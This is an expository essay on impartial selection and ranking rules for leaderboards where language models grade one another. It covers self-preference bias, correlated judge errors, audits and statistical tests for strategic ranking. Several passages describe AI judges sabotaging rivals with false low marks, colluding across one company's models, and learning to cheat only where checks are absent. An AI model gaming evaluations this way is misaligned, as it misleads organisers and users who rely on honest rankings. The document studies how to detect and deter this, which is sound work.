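Some organisers do not need an exact number of winners. A conference can accept a few more papers than planned, and a leaderboard can award a badge to every model that qualifies. Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PEERNOMINATION*, use this freedom to avoid groups altogether. Each of n contestants ranks m others, and m others rank it in turn. A reviewer's ranking nominates the contestants in its top

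(k/n) × m

places, where k is the intended number of winners. If this is 2.3, the top two get a nomination for certain and the third gets one with a probability of 0.3. A contestant wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it. The rule considers each contestant separately and uses only other contestants' rankings of it, so nobody can affect their own result.

Suppose the organiser wants one winner from six models, and each ranks the other five. Under the formula, first place in a ranking brings a nomination with probability 5/6. A model that all five others rank first has about a 96% chance of getting the three nominations it needs. But if no model comes first in more than two rankings, nobody wins.

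The rule picks the intended number of winners only on average, and only if the reviewers largely agree on who is best. Mattei and colleagues give an example with three contestants, where contestant 1 prefers 2, 2 prefers 3 and 3 prefers 1. The organiser wants one winner, but each contestant has a 2/3 chance of winning, independently of the others. All three win 30% of the time, nobody wins 4% of the time, and exactly one wins only 22% of the time.

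In more ordinary cases, a small adjustment to the number of nominations corrects the average. With 130 contestants, nine reviews each and 30 intended winners, the rule selects about 27 on average, and adding 0.13 to the formula brings this close to 30. The organiser has to fix the adjustment before seeing the reviews. Otherwise a contestant could rank others dishonestly to reduce the number of winners and get the organiser to relax the standard for everyone. Mattei and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, but in their simulations PeerNomination was more accurate than Exact Dollar Partition.

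If the number of winners can vary, a selection rule doesn't need to use chance. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) describes a rule in which the organiser takes each contestant in turn, deletes the nominations that contestant made, and checks whether the contestant would then be in first place, with ties broken by a fixed order. Everyone who passes wins. All the winners have either the highest number of nominations or one fewer, and if each judge names only one rival, there are never more than two winners.

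Credible Subset, a rule by David Kurokawa and others that Aziz and colleagues review, is impartial, but it sometimes selects nobody. It draws the winners at random from the top k contestants and those who could have reached the top k by withholding their scores. It works well when each contestant reviews only a few others. But if twelve models all judge one another for a single prize, and nobody could have overtaken the leader by withholding scores, the leader has only a one-in-twelve chance of winning, and otherwise nobody wins.

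### When one developer has several models

An impartial rule stops a contestant from improving its own chance of winning, but not from improving someone else's. In the six-model example, suppose one company owns both B and D. If all the marks are honest, neither wins. If D gives A a 0, A's average drops to 6 and B wins the first group with 8. If B gives C a 0, D wins the second group with 6. The company then wins both prizes with two false marks, although the rule is impartial for each model taken separately.

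Two companies could make the same bargain, and any rule that prevents it can do little better than choosing the winner at random. Alon and colleagues proved that if a rule for choosing a single winner from n contestants leaves no pair a way to gain together, it cannot guarantee more than 1/(n − 1) of the leader's nominations. A random draw that ignores the nominations guarantees 1/n. With twelve models, such a rule can therefore guarantee at most 1/11, compared with 1/12 for a random draw.

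The proof extends the earlier ones. When nobody nominates anyone, at least two contestants each have at most a 1/(n − 1) chance of winning. If these two nominate each other, at least one of them must not gain, or the pair would have a reason to collude. That contestant can then withdraw its nomination of the other without changing its own chance of winning, and it becomes the only contestant with a nomination.

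The organiser can remove a single company's incentive for sabotage by putting all its models in the same group and fixing the number of winners from each group. The company's models then judge only other companies' models, and their reports don't affect how many of them win. This restriction reduces the number of possible groupings. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used eight models, two from each of four companies, so there are only three ways to divide them into two equal groups without splitting a company. The organiser also has to know who owns each model, and the method doesn't protect against companies that collude in secret.

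### What an impartial rule leaves uncorrected

An impartial rule removes judges' reason to lie but gives them no reason to be careful. Fischer and Klimm consider it reasonable to expect honesty from people who cannot affect their own result. But some students in Bonn and Erfurt paid to harm rivals when there was no prize to win, and a model might also do harm for no gain. In the earlier formula for a rival's score, an impartial rule removes the reason for G, the deduction made for gain, but does not reduce H, honest underrating.

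Self-preference also remains a problem. Under the two-group rule, models don't score themselves, but a judge may score a related model in the other group too generously. Putting all of a company's models in the same group prevents this among those models, but a judge may still favour another company's model that was trained on the judge's answers.

Individual errors also matter more because each model has fewer judges. In the six-model example, each model gets three marks instead of five. If the judges' errors are independent and equally large, the typical error in a model's average rises by 29%. A generally harsh judge does less damage, since it scores every model in the other group and lowers all their averages equally. But it doesn't lower the averages in its own group, so averages from different groups are not comparable.

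Finally, these guarantees assume that contestants care only about whether they win. Alon and colleagues showed that their main result also holds if contestants like to see the rivals they support win. A company may instead want a particular rival to lose. In the six-model example, A wins its prize whatever it reports, but it can make D the other winner by marking C down. If customers choose between the two winners, A's developer gains from a weaker competitor on the list.

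### From winners to a full ranking

A leaderboard usually has to rank every model, which is harder than choosing winners. An organiser might work out each model's place after leaving out the marks that model gave, but the resulting places can conflict. Suppose A and B each get a 9 from C, a 9 from D and a 3 from each other, and everyone gives C and D a 5. A's average is 7. Without the marks A gave, B's average is 9, so A comes second. The same calculation puts B second, so no model comes first.

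Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, call a ranking rule impartial if the ranking a contestant submits never affects its own place. With two contestants, such a rule has to fix the order in advance, because a contestant that could move its rival would also move itself. With three, no impartial rule without a random draw allows every contestant to reach every place. With four or more, such a rule exists, and it can also ensure that no contestant drops a place because a judge ranked it higher. With five or more, a different impartial rule can ensure that if all the contestants submit the same ranking, that ranking is the result.

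These rules show what is possible, but they would make poor leaderboards. The rule for four or more contestants uses only whether each judge ranked one particular rival above or below itself. The rule for five or more bases the result on the rankings of only three contestants.

Another limit applies however many contestants there are. Cembrano and colleagues proved that an impartial ranking rule must sometimes place one contestant above another even though every judge ranked them the other way round. They also discuss a stricter requirement, that a contestant cannot affect whether it finishes above any given rival. No rule that meets this requirement allows every contestant to reach every place.

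The two-group rule can produce a full ranking if the organiser alternates between the groups. In the six-model example, group 1 has the order A, B, F and group 2 has C, D, E. If a coin toss gives group 1 the odd-numbered places, the result is A, C, B, D, F, E. No model can change its own place, because the other group ranks the models in its group and the coin toss decides which places each group gets. But B finishes below C, and E below F, although every honest judge would have ranked B above C and E above F.

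Randomised rules can do better. In *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018) designed several that are impartial and closely imitate ordinary ranking methods. These may work less well for a leaderboard with only a few models, since one misplaced model matters more in a short list.

### Use on AI leaderboards

No AI leaderboard appears to use an impartial rule. The leaderboard by Gao and colleagues is less impartial than most, because each model ranks its own answer along with the others and can directly improve its own rank. Margalit and colleagues exclude self-scores from their ranking of 12 models, but they acknowledge that a model can still affect its own rank through the scores it gives its competitors.

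If Margalit and colleagues split the models into two groups of six, they would need 72 scores per question instead of 132, but each answer would get six scores instead of eleven. The split might lose less expertise than it would at a human conference, where reviewers from another field may not understand a paper, because these models already judge questions on every subject. Margalit and colleagues see group-based rules as a natural next step if developers start to train or prompt models to do well on leaderboards that rely on peer scores.

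## Do hidden names, excluded self-scores and outside judges solve the problem?

These measures only partly solve the problem. Excluding self-scores stops a model from raising its own score, but it can still lower its rivals' scores. Hiding names makes particular rivals harder to identify, and adding judges reduces the effect of each false score. The incentive for sabotage disappears only if neither the judge nor its owner has a stake in the ranking, and few models that are good enough to grade meet that condition.

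| Measure | Effect on sabotage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring self-scores | None | A model can still mark its rivals down |
| Ignoring scores for the judge's own family | None | A model can still mark down other companies' models |
| Hiding names | Hides the target | Style can reveal the author, and a judge can mark everyone down |
| Adding judges | Dilutes each false mark | Judges share mistakes, and one company may own several judges |
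| Using a judge whose company has no entry | Removes the incentive | Such judges are scarce and can still be biased |
| Using human voters | Removes the incentive for voters without a stake | Interested parties can vote too |
| Checking answers automatically | Removes the judge | Many tasks have no checkable answer |

### Twelve models that write, answer and grade

Margalit and colleagues combined several of these precautions in January 2026. Each of their 12 models, which came from nine companies, wrote 35 questions on factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. All 12 models answered all 420 questions, with the same web search results provided for those on current events. Each model then scored every answer from 1 to 10.

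The models graded the answers three times: once with the authors' names shown and the answers in random order, once with the names hidden and the order fixed, and once with the names hidden and the order random. The final ranking used the scores from the third condition. Excluding self-scores, each condition produced 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments.

To test whether the scores reflected correctness, the researchers repeated the last condition on questions with known answers. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was 0.904, where 1 would be a perfect match. On 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K, it was 0.873. Models' scores for themselves correlated much less closely with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA. Both tests are old and public, so the models may have seen some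 of the answers in training, which would have made the grading easier than usual.

On the questions the models had written, the peer scores agreed only moderately with a human's grades. One of the researchers graded a sample, and on 540 answers these grades had a correlation of 0.520 with the average peer scores. This figure should be lower than the earlier ones, because it compares single answers rather than averages over hundreds of answers. The researcher also gave about 90% of the answers at least 7 out of 10, so the sample contained few bad answers for the graders to agree on.

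Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. With a fixed order, the model in first position scored 0.39 points higher than with a random order. The same model was always first, so the effect may partly reflect something about that model.

Writing the questions gives contestants another way to influence the result. On average, a model scored only 0.04 points higher on its own questions than on other models' questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 higher and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 lower. A developer could train a model to write questions that suit it, and no rule about marks would prevent that.

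The judges in this study had no evident motive for sabotage. The prompt described the task as grading answers for a benchmark but did not mention that the judges' own ranks depended on the result. The high correlations therefore apply to peer grading without such a motive.

### What excluding self-scores leaves open

Margalit and colleagues write that excluding self-ratings "does not guarantee impartial selection", because the marks a model gives its competitors still affect its own rank. Removing that influence requires an impartial rule, such as the two-group rule.

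Self-exclusion gives harsh judges a small advantage, even when their harshness isn't sabotage. If one of 12 models marks everyone a point lower than the other judges do, it gains 0.09 points on every rival. In the study, higher-ranked models tended to be harsher judges (a correlation of −0.685 between generosity and peer score). Better models may notice more mistakes, but the advantage from self-exclusion would add slightly to the pattern.

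An organiser can correct for harsh judging by rescaling each judge's marks to the same average and spread. When Margalit and colleagues did this, the top five stayed in the same order and no model moved more than two places. Rescaling removes the gain from marking everyone down equally, but it does not stop a judge from marking down only its closest rivals.

Excluding self-scores can also change which model ranks first. Gao and colleagues merged six models' rankings with and without each model's ranking of itself, and concluded that the difference was small. But on one set of mathematics questions, excluding the self-rankings moved GPT-4o's average place from 2.25 to 2.51, which put it behind the new leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2.33.

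Some leaderboards go further and never let a judge score its own company's models. This prevents judges from favouring those models, but it means different companies' models are scored by different sets of judges. Suppose there are four judges from four companies, and one is a point harsher than the rest. The harsh judge lowers the average of a model from a fifth company, which all four judges score, by a quarter of a point. Models from the other three judges' companies have only three judges each, so their averages fall by a third of a point, while the averages of models from the harsh judge's own company don't change.

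### Hiding the names

Labeling work as the judge's own or as another's can change its score even when nothing is at stake. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Because the models wrote nothing, they could not be identified by their style. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7.

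Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections overall, after the researchers adjusted for quality and harshness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. With labels, selections presented as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those presented as another language model's scored about 4.5, whoever had really made them. The "own" label raised scores relative to the unlabelled ratings, and the "other" label lowered them. Hiding the author therefore prevents judges from marking work down because it is labelled as another model's.

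In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, showing the models' real names slightly weakened self-preference. This may be because a judge can recognize its own answer from a product name only if it knows its own name, whereas the words "your own" identify the answer directly.

Organisers also need to remove less obvious labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), changing only a document's filename shifted the scores judges gave it, though not in a clear direction.

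The text itself is harder to disguise than the name, because models differ in word choice, answer length and layout. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these traces identify an author. For models with public weights, calculating which model was most likely to produce a given answer identified the author with a precision above 80%. A cruder comparison for closed models was right more than 40% of the time. A judge that only reads the answers may do worse, but a judge that is also a contestant has the advantage that it can compare the answers with what it would have written itself.

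Rewriting the answers helps only up to a point. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing some words with synonyms made judges favour their own answers less. But when the judge paraphrased the answers so that they no longer differed in style, it recognised its own work more often and its harmful self-preference increased. The researchers attribute this to the judge now choosing the answer whose content it agreed with. Rewriting also changes the work being judged, so it is unsuitable for a contest that rewards good writing.

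Hiding names does not protect against a judge that marks everyone down, because the judge does not need to know who wrote each answer. When the organiser excludes self-scores, the judge can give every answer a low mark, including its own, without lowering its own average. If self-scores counted, this tactic would lower its average as much as its rivals' and gain it nothing. An organiser who hides names and excludes self-scores should therefore also rescale the marks.

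### Judges from a contestant's family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism in a panel where no judge graded its own text. The judges and contestants came from four families of models with public weights. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders on 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 verdicts.

Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi none, but Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the contestant the same and compared the judges:

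| Contestant's family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured their own family, and the Yi judge did so as much as the Qwen judge. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar writing but does not prove it, since good writing might also be more predictable to a judge.

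The order of the answers was a separate problem. When the researchers swapped the two answers, judges named a different winner in 55.4% of cases, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Gemma must often have been choosing by position, because indecision alone would not produce so many reversals. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

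When one judge came from the same model family as a contestant, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with one judge from each family. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results depend on the choice of judges, and not letting a contestant's family dominate the panel. A balanced panel spreads family favouritism more evenly, but its judges all still come from competing families.

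### Nine judges and about two votes

Evaluators often add judges hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

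If the judges had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli expressed the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, the judges provide the equivalent of k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Nine judges therefore provide nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if they are perfectly correlated. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

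Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, but the panel did no better on a different task with fixed correct answers, where it had 1.99 effective votes.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than for any two models from the same company. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. More complex ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority on another.

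Adding judges continues to dilute a lone saboteur's effect even after it has stopped improving accuracy. If one of nine judges takes 2 points off a rival's score, the rival's average falls by 0.22, however closely the judges' honest mistakes are related. Taking the median instead of the average limits the damage further. If four judges give a rival 7, 8, 8 and 8, and one of them changes an 8 to a 0, the average drops from 7.75 to 5.75, but the median drops only from 8 to 7.5.

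Adding judges doesn't dilute sabotage if they all respond to the incentive in the same way. If all nine judges on a panel take off 2 points, both the average and the median fall by 2. Models that make the same mistakes might also react alike to a prize, but Kohli's experiment couldn't test this because its judges had nothing to win.

*Decentralized Arena* (2026) takes dilution much further. It has 66 models compare each other's answers, so a single judge has little power, and its results reach a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments. But the judges are still contestants, and a company that enters ten models has ten of them.

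### Replacing the judge

An evaluator who distrusts one judge can repeat the comparison with another company's model. Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this method in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main verdicts, but dropped one of six planned judges after seeing some results. The other five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine older systems. People had already voted on every pair at Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one.

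Han and Kim had predicted that the ranking would stay much the same whichever model judged it, and it did not. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the difference between a judge's ranking and the voters' ranking can be given as the number of pairs in the opposite order:

| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order to the voters' ranking | Extra support for its own company's systems, relative to voters (percentage points) |
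|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | −13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | +12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | −3.9 |

Flash-Lite, the judge that most favoured its own company, was also one of the two that best matched the voters. The voters had put a Google system first and the three Anthropic systems last, so Flash-Lite's bias towards Google and Haiku's bias against Anthropic mostly exaggerated the voters' own order.

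The voters had a clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems that the study compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of those pairs and got the same one wrong, so requiring the two to agree gained nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may be why it did badly.

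A second judge can therefore expose a poor one, but two judges who agree may both be wrong. Han and Kim also cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team. When all 12 of its judges preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had one voter, whose choice may have been careless or unusual, so not every disagreement was the judges' mistake.

None of these judges was an outsider, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had systems in the ranking. A judge from a company with no entry and no other interest in the result has no incentive to mark anyone down, but it can still be biased. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than the voters did, even though it is an OpenAI model.

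The main difficulty is finding a good enough outside judge, since the companies with the best judges usually want their own models in the ranking. A weaker judge needs human labels to correct it. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025 that a judge no more accurate than the models it evaluates can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half.

### Correcting judges towards their rivals' average

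An organiser without outside judges or human labels may treat the average of all the judges as the truth and correct any judge that differs from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *UDA* with ten models that were both the judges and the contestants. They trained a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict changed the contestants' ratings, so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the group's average.

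On 100 new prompts, the correction reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ones from 0.651 to 0.812. The uncorrected average of all ten judges' ratings had a higher correlation, at 0.89. An organiser who already has ratings from all ten might therefore do better to average them without the correction.

A further test showed that judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. The network normally received information about how similar each answer was to the judge's own, which helped it discount self-preference. Without this information, the network made the judges agree even more, reducing the spread by 66.2%, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus" and warn that their method may reinforce a bias if most judges share it.

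Rivals who all gain from marking down the leader could produce such a bias. Suppose the leader's answer deserves a 9. Four rivals give it a 6 and a fifth honestly gives it a 9, so the average is 6.6. If the organiser then moves every mark halfway towards that average, the four false marks rise to 6.3 and the honest one drops to 7.8, but the leader's average is still 6.6.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simplified proof that moving judges towards their average never increases their total error. In this example, the total stays the same. Before the correction, four judges were 3 points too low and one was exactly right, for a total error of 12. Afterwards, four are 2.7 too low and one is 1.2 too low, which also adds up to 12. The correction has moved part of the error onto the only honest judge. It has also halved the gap between the honest and dishonest marks, a gap that might have alerted the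 organiser. An organiser who instead discards the judge furthest from the average will discard the honest one, and the leader's score will drop to 6.

### Human voters with a stake

When humans vote, the models have no influence over the marks, but a developer's staff or supporters can still vote. Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models to estimate how much someone with a stake in the result could change the rankings by voting insincerely, asking questions that suit one model, or entering extra models. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining methods raised one by 45. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2% of the votes.

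Fleisig and colleagues calculated these results from old data and did not try to change a live ranking. The voting results also assume that the voter can tell which models wrote the answers. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and the number of false votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total, so smaller leaderboards, such as those for particular subjects, are easier to influence.

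Organisers can require voters to log in, look for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, and give different kinds of question equal weight. Fleisig and colleagues also tried a scoring formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this formula, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

A developer may also benefit from how a leaderboard is run. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that private testing before release and uneven sampling of models gave some companies an advantage on Chatbot Arena. Arena disputed parts of their claims and said it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience.

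### Answers that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a judge, by comparing the solution of a mathematics problem with the known result or by running code against a set of tests. If the contestants have no influence over the questions or the tests, they cannot lower a rival's score.

Scoring models only on correct answers misses part of what people want from them. Gao and colleagues compared two rankings of their six models with human voters' ranking. On GSM8K, the ranking by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.32 with the voters' ranking, while the ranking from the models' judgments of one another reached 0.94. On the factual questions of MMLU, the correlations were similar, at 0.93 and 0.92. Capable models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so accuracy hardly separates them, and harder problems would probably help. An organiser can test code automatically and let the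 models grade each other's essays, but if both results count towards one ranking, a model can still rise by marking down its rivals' essays.

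## Can checking judges or paying them for accuracy deter downgrading?

An organiser can deter downgrading by checking the judges, but only if the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain. This is hard to arrange when honest judges disagree about the task. Paying judges to agree with each other works only while nearly all of them are honest. Both methods keep contestants as judges, which an organiser may accept because good outside judges are scarce and impartial rules sometimes fail to select the best contestant.

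### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a false low mark raises the judge's chance of winning a prize worth V by Δ. The organiser audits each mark with probability a and imposes a penalty F if the mark is false. Cheating then costs the judge more than it brings in if

ΔV < aF

If the prize is worth 100 and a false mark adds two percentage points to the judge's chance of winning, the judge gains 2 on average. With a 1% audit, the penalty has to be above 200 to deter this. Li and colleagues proved that in a ring of five, the same false mark can be worth five times as much at the same risk. The penalty then has to be above 1,000. Auditing 10% of marks would lower these figures to 20 and 100.

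This assumes that an audit always recognises a false mark and never mistakes an honest one for it. If an audit flags false marks with probability d and honest marks with probability f, honest judges risk the penalty too, and only the difference deters cheating:

ΔV < a(d − f)F

If an audit flags half of the false marks it checks and a tenth of the honest ones, the penalty needed to deter downgrading rises from 200 points to 500. Honest judges would then lose half a point per mark on average, and some companies might refuse to let their models judge.

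Audits are more effective on a leaderboard with many questions, because a judge has to give many false marks to move a rival's average. If it takes false marks on 420 questions to gain those two percentage points, a 1% audit has a 98.5% chance of checking at least one of them. A penalty of just over 2 would then be enough, provided that the audit can recognise the false mark. This is difficult with essays, where a one-point deduction looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

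Weak enforcement may change behaviour without preventing much harm. In some of Li and colleagues' simulations, agents that followed a formula chose their own allies. Two allies who gave each other top scores twice within five rounds had a 30% chance of being caught. In areas of 100 agents with no limit on alliances, this detection reduced the average number of allies from 74 to about 50. However, it only reduced the loss in the total value of accepted papers, compared with an honest conference, from 40% to 35%.

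The condition also assumes that judges weigh gains against penalties. The language models in the same study responded weakly when sabotage became more profitable, so they might respond weakly to a larger penalty too. Li and colleagues did not vary the audit rate or the penalty for these models.

### What a model can lose

The most obvious penalty is to remove the model from the ranking, but this takes away only what the model had a chance of winning. With six equally good models and a prize of 100, a place in the contest is worth about 17, so if 1% of marks are audited, a cheating judge loses only 0.17 on average. If cheating gains the judge 2, the organiser would have to audit more than 12% of marks to outweigh that gain, or keep the 1% audit and ban the model from more than twelve such contests. The loss also falls on the developer, who can respond by retraining the model, whereas a model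 that has finished training can respond only if its prompt mentions the ban.

Discarding a false mark is too mild a penalty to deter downgrading. The judge loses its gain only if the organiser finds the mark, so with a 1% audit, a judge that stood to gain 2 still expects to gain 1.98. Discarding all of the judge's marks adds little, because under self-exclusion its honest marks could not raise its own average anyway. Losing the right to judge is a penalty only where judging is rewarded, as it is for operators on the Fortytwo network.

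In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract the penalty from the model's reward. Training follows the average reward, so the same condition applies. But if only one false mark in a hundred leads to a penalty, the model may give many false marks that increase its reward before it is first penalized. Frequent checks with small penalties would give a steadier signal. The model might also learn to cheat only on the kinds of questions developers cannot check.

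### Questions with known answers

To audit a judge, the organiser needs something to compare its marks with. The organiser can mix in answers of known quality, such as a correct proof, a proof with a planted error, or a program that has passed its tests. A human expert can also mark a random sample of ordinary answers. Reading the judge's explanation is a poor substitute, because it may not mention the stakes even if they affected the verdict.

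A judge's ratings have to be compared with something the judge can't influence. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate. If the committee rewards members whose ratings match the final decision, this member can always earn the reward by giving a low rating and vetoing the candidate.

Since honest judges make mistakes too, the organiser has to compare the judge's error rates on rivals' and outsiders' answers, which takes many test answers. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers from outsiders and 20% of those from a rival. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs about 200 correct answers from each group. The test answers also have to look like the rest, or a judge could grade the test answers honestly and cheat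 on the others.

Checking judges against known answers works best for mathematics and code, where a program could often replace the judge. For essays and advice, the organiser depends on marks given by people, so an audit is reliable only to the extent that those people agree.

### A statistical test for strategic ranking

*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for sabotage across a whole group of judges. It applies when each judge ranks several works, and it checks whether the judges' rankings help their own works more than chance would explain.

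For each judge, the test takes the final place of the judge's own work and subtracts the average place it would have had if the judge had ranked the others at random. The test statistic, τ, is the total over all judges:

τ = sum of (actual place of own work − average place under a random ranking)

First place is 1, so a negative number means the ranking helped the judge who made it. If a judge's work came third but would have come fourth on average under a random ranking, that adds −1 to the total.

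An honest ranking can also happen to help the judge who made it, so the test compares the real τ with values calculated under random authorship. It keeps all the rankings but reassigns the works to different authors at random, never making a judge the author of a work it ranked, and calculates τ again. If the judges were honest, it should not matter whose work was whose, so the test reports manipulation if the real τ is lower than nearly all the values from 100 or more such reassignments.

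To run the test, the organiser needs to know who wrote each work, who ranked it, how each judge ranked the works assigned to it, and how the final order follows from the rankings. The test also assumes that the organiser assigned works to judges at random and that honest judges' errors are unrelated to their own work. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that, if both assumptions hold, a test set at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

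To measure how often the test detects real manipulation, they had 55 students play a ranking game and told them to manipulate it. Each student played one of 20 contestants with a known value, saw the values of four others, and ranked those four. The students played against honest computer players in the first four rounds and against each other in the fifth. The researchers ran the test both with and without a set of impartial rankings, which here gave the true order:

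| Round | Opponents | Detection rate with impartial rankings | Detection rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest computer players | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest computer players | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest computer players | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest computer players | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 9% | 8% |

Detection improved as the students became better at cheating, because the test detects only manipulation that succeeds. In the first round, half of those whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth, 96% ranked their closest competitors last, which does help.

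Without impartial rankings, the test measures success against what the other players reported. Those players were cheating too, so a tactic designed to beat honest opponents might not have worked against them. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low rate in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of players. When they simulated many other assignments, the test with impartial rankings did better than chance in every round. It also still worked despite considerable errors in those rankings, so an imperfect ranking from a teacher or an expert would be enough.

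The test cannot work on a leaderboard where every model ranks every rival. Each judge ranks all the work except its own, so the authors can be assigned in only one way and there is nothing to compare τ with. An organiser could solve this by having each model rank a few randomly chosen rivals on each question, then combining the evidence from many questions.

The assumption about honest errors is harder to meet. A language model that gets a question wrong tends to reject its rivals' correct answers. This helps its own answer even if the model isn't acting strategically, so the test could wrongly classify it as sabotage.

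Even when the test correctly detects sabotage, it does not identify who is responsible. Stelmakh and colleagues consider this an advantage because the test puts no pressure on individuals, but the organiser also does not know whom to penalise. The test is more useful for deciding whether there is enough sabotage to justify an impartial rule despite its drawbacks.

### A bonus for agreeing with the others

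An organiser can reward judges whose marks match those of the other judges, instead of looking for false marks. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried this with funding applications to its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme due in October 2013. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules, which follow a scheme that Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari devised for allocating telescope time.

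NSF placed the proposals in groups of about 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven proposals from the same group, and NSF disqualified anyone who didn't. A proposal got six points from a reviewer who ranked it first, five from one who ranked it second, and so on down to zero. NSF ranked each group by these points, then adjusted the ranking with a bonus for good reviewing.

To calculate the bonus, NSF compared each reviewer's order with the order of the same seven proposals in the overall ranking and added up how many places each proposal was off. With a total of Q, the bonus was

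B = 2a × (24 − Q)/24

Here a is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals, and 24 is the value of Q for a reversed order. Perfect agreement therefore moved the reviewer's own proposal up by about two places. If the overall order was A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the reviewer ranked them D, A, E, G, F, B, C, Q was 18 and the bonus was worth half a place.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated a group of 25 applicants in which the best 15% of proposals got funding. One applicant with a borderline proposal reversed the order of the seven proposals they were judging. Without the bonus, this raised the applicant's chance of funding by as much as 30%. With the bonus, it lowered that chance by about 8%, so the bonus deterred this kind of cheating.

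A reviewer who sabotages more selectively loses less of the bonus. Suppose a reviewer ranks six proposals honestly but moves B from second place to last. Q is then 10, and the reviewer loses 0.83 of a place in bonus. B loses five of a possible 42 points, which is worth about three places in a group of 25 with evenly spread scores. The reviewer therefore gains about two places on B but falls slightly relative to everyone else. This helps the reviewer if B is the only proposal keeping them from a grant.

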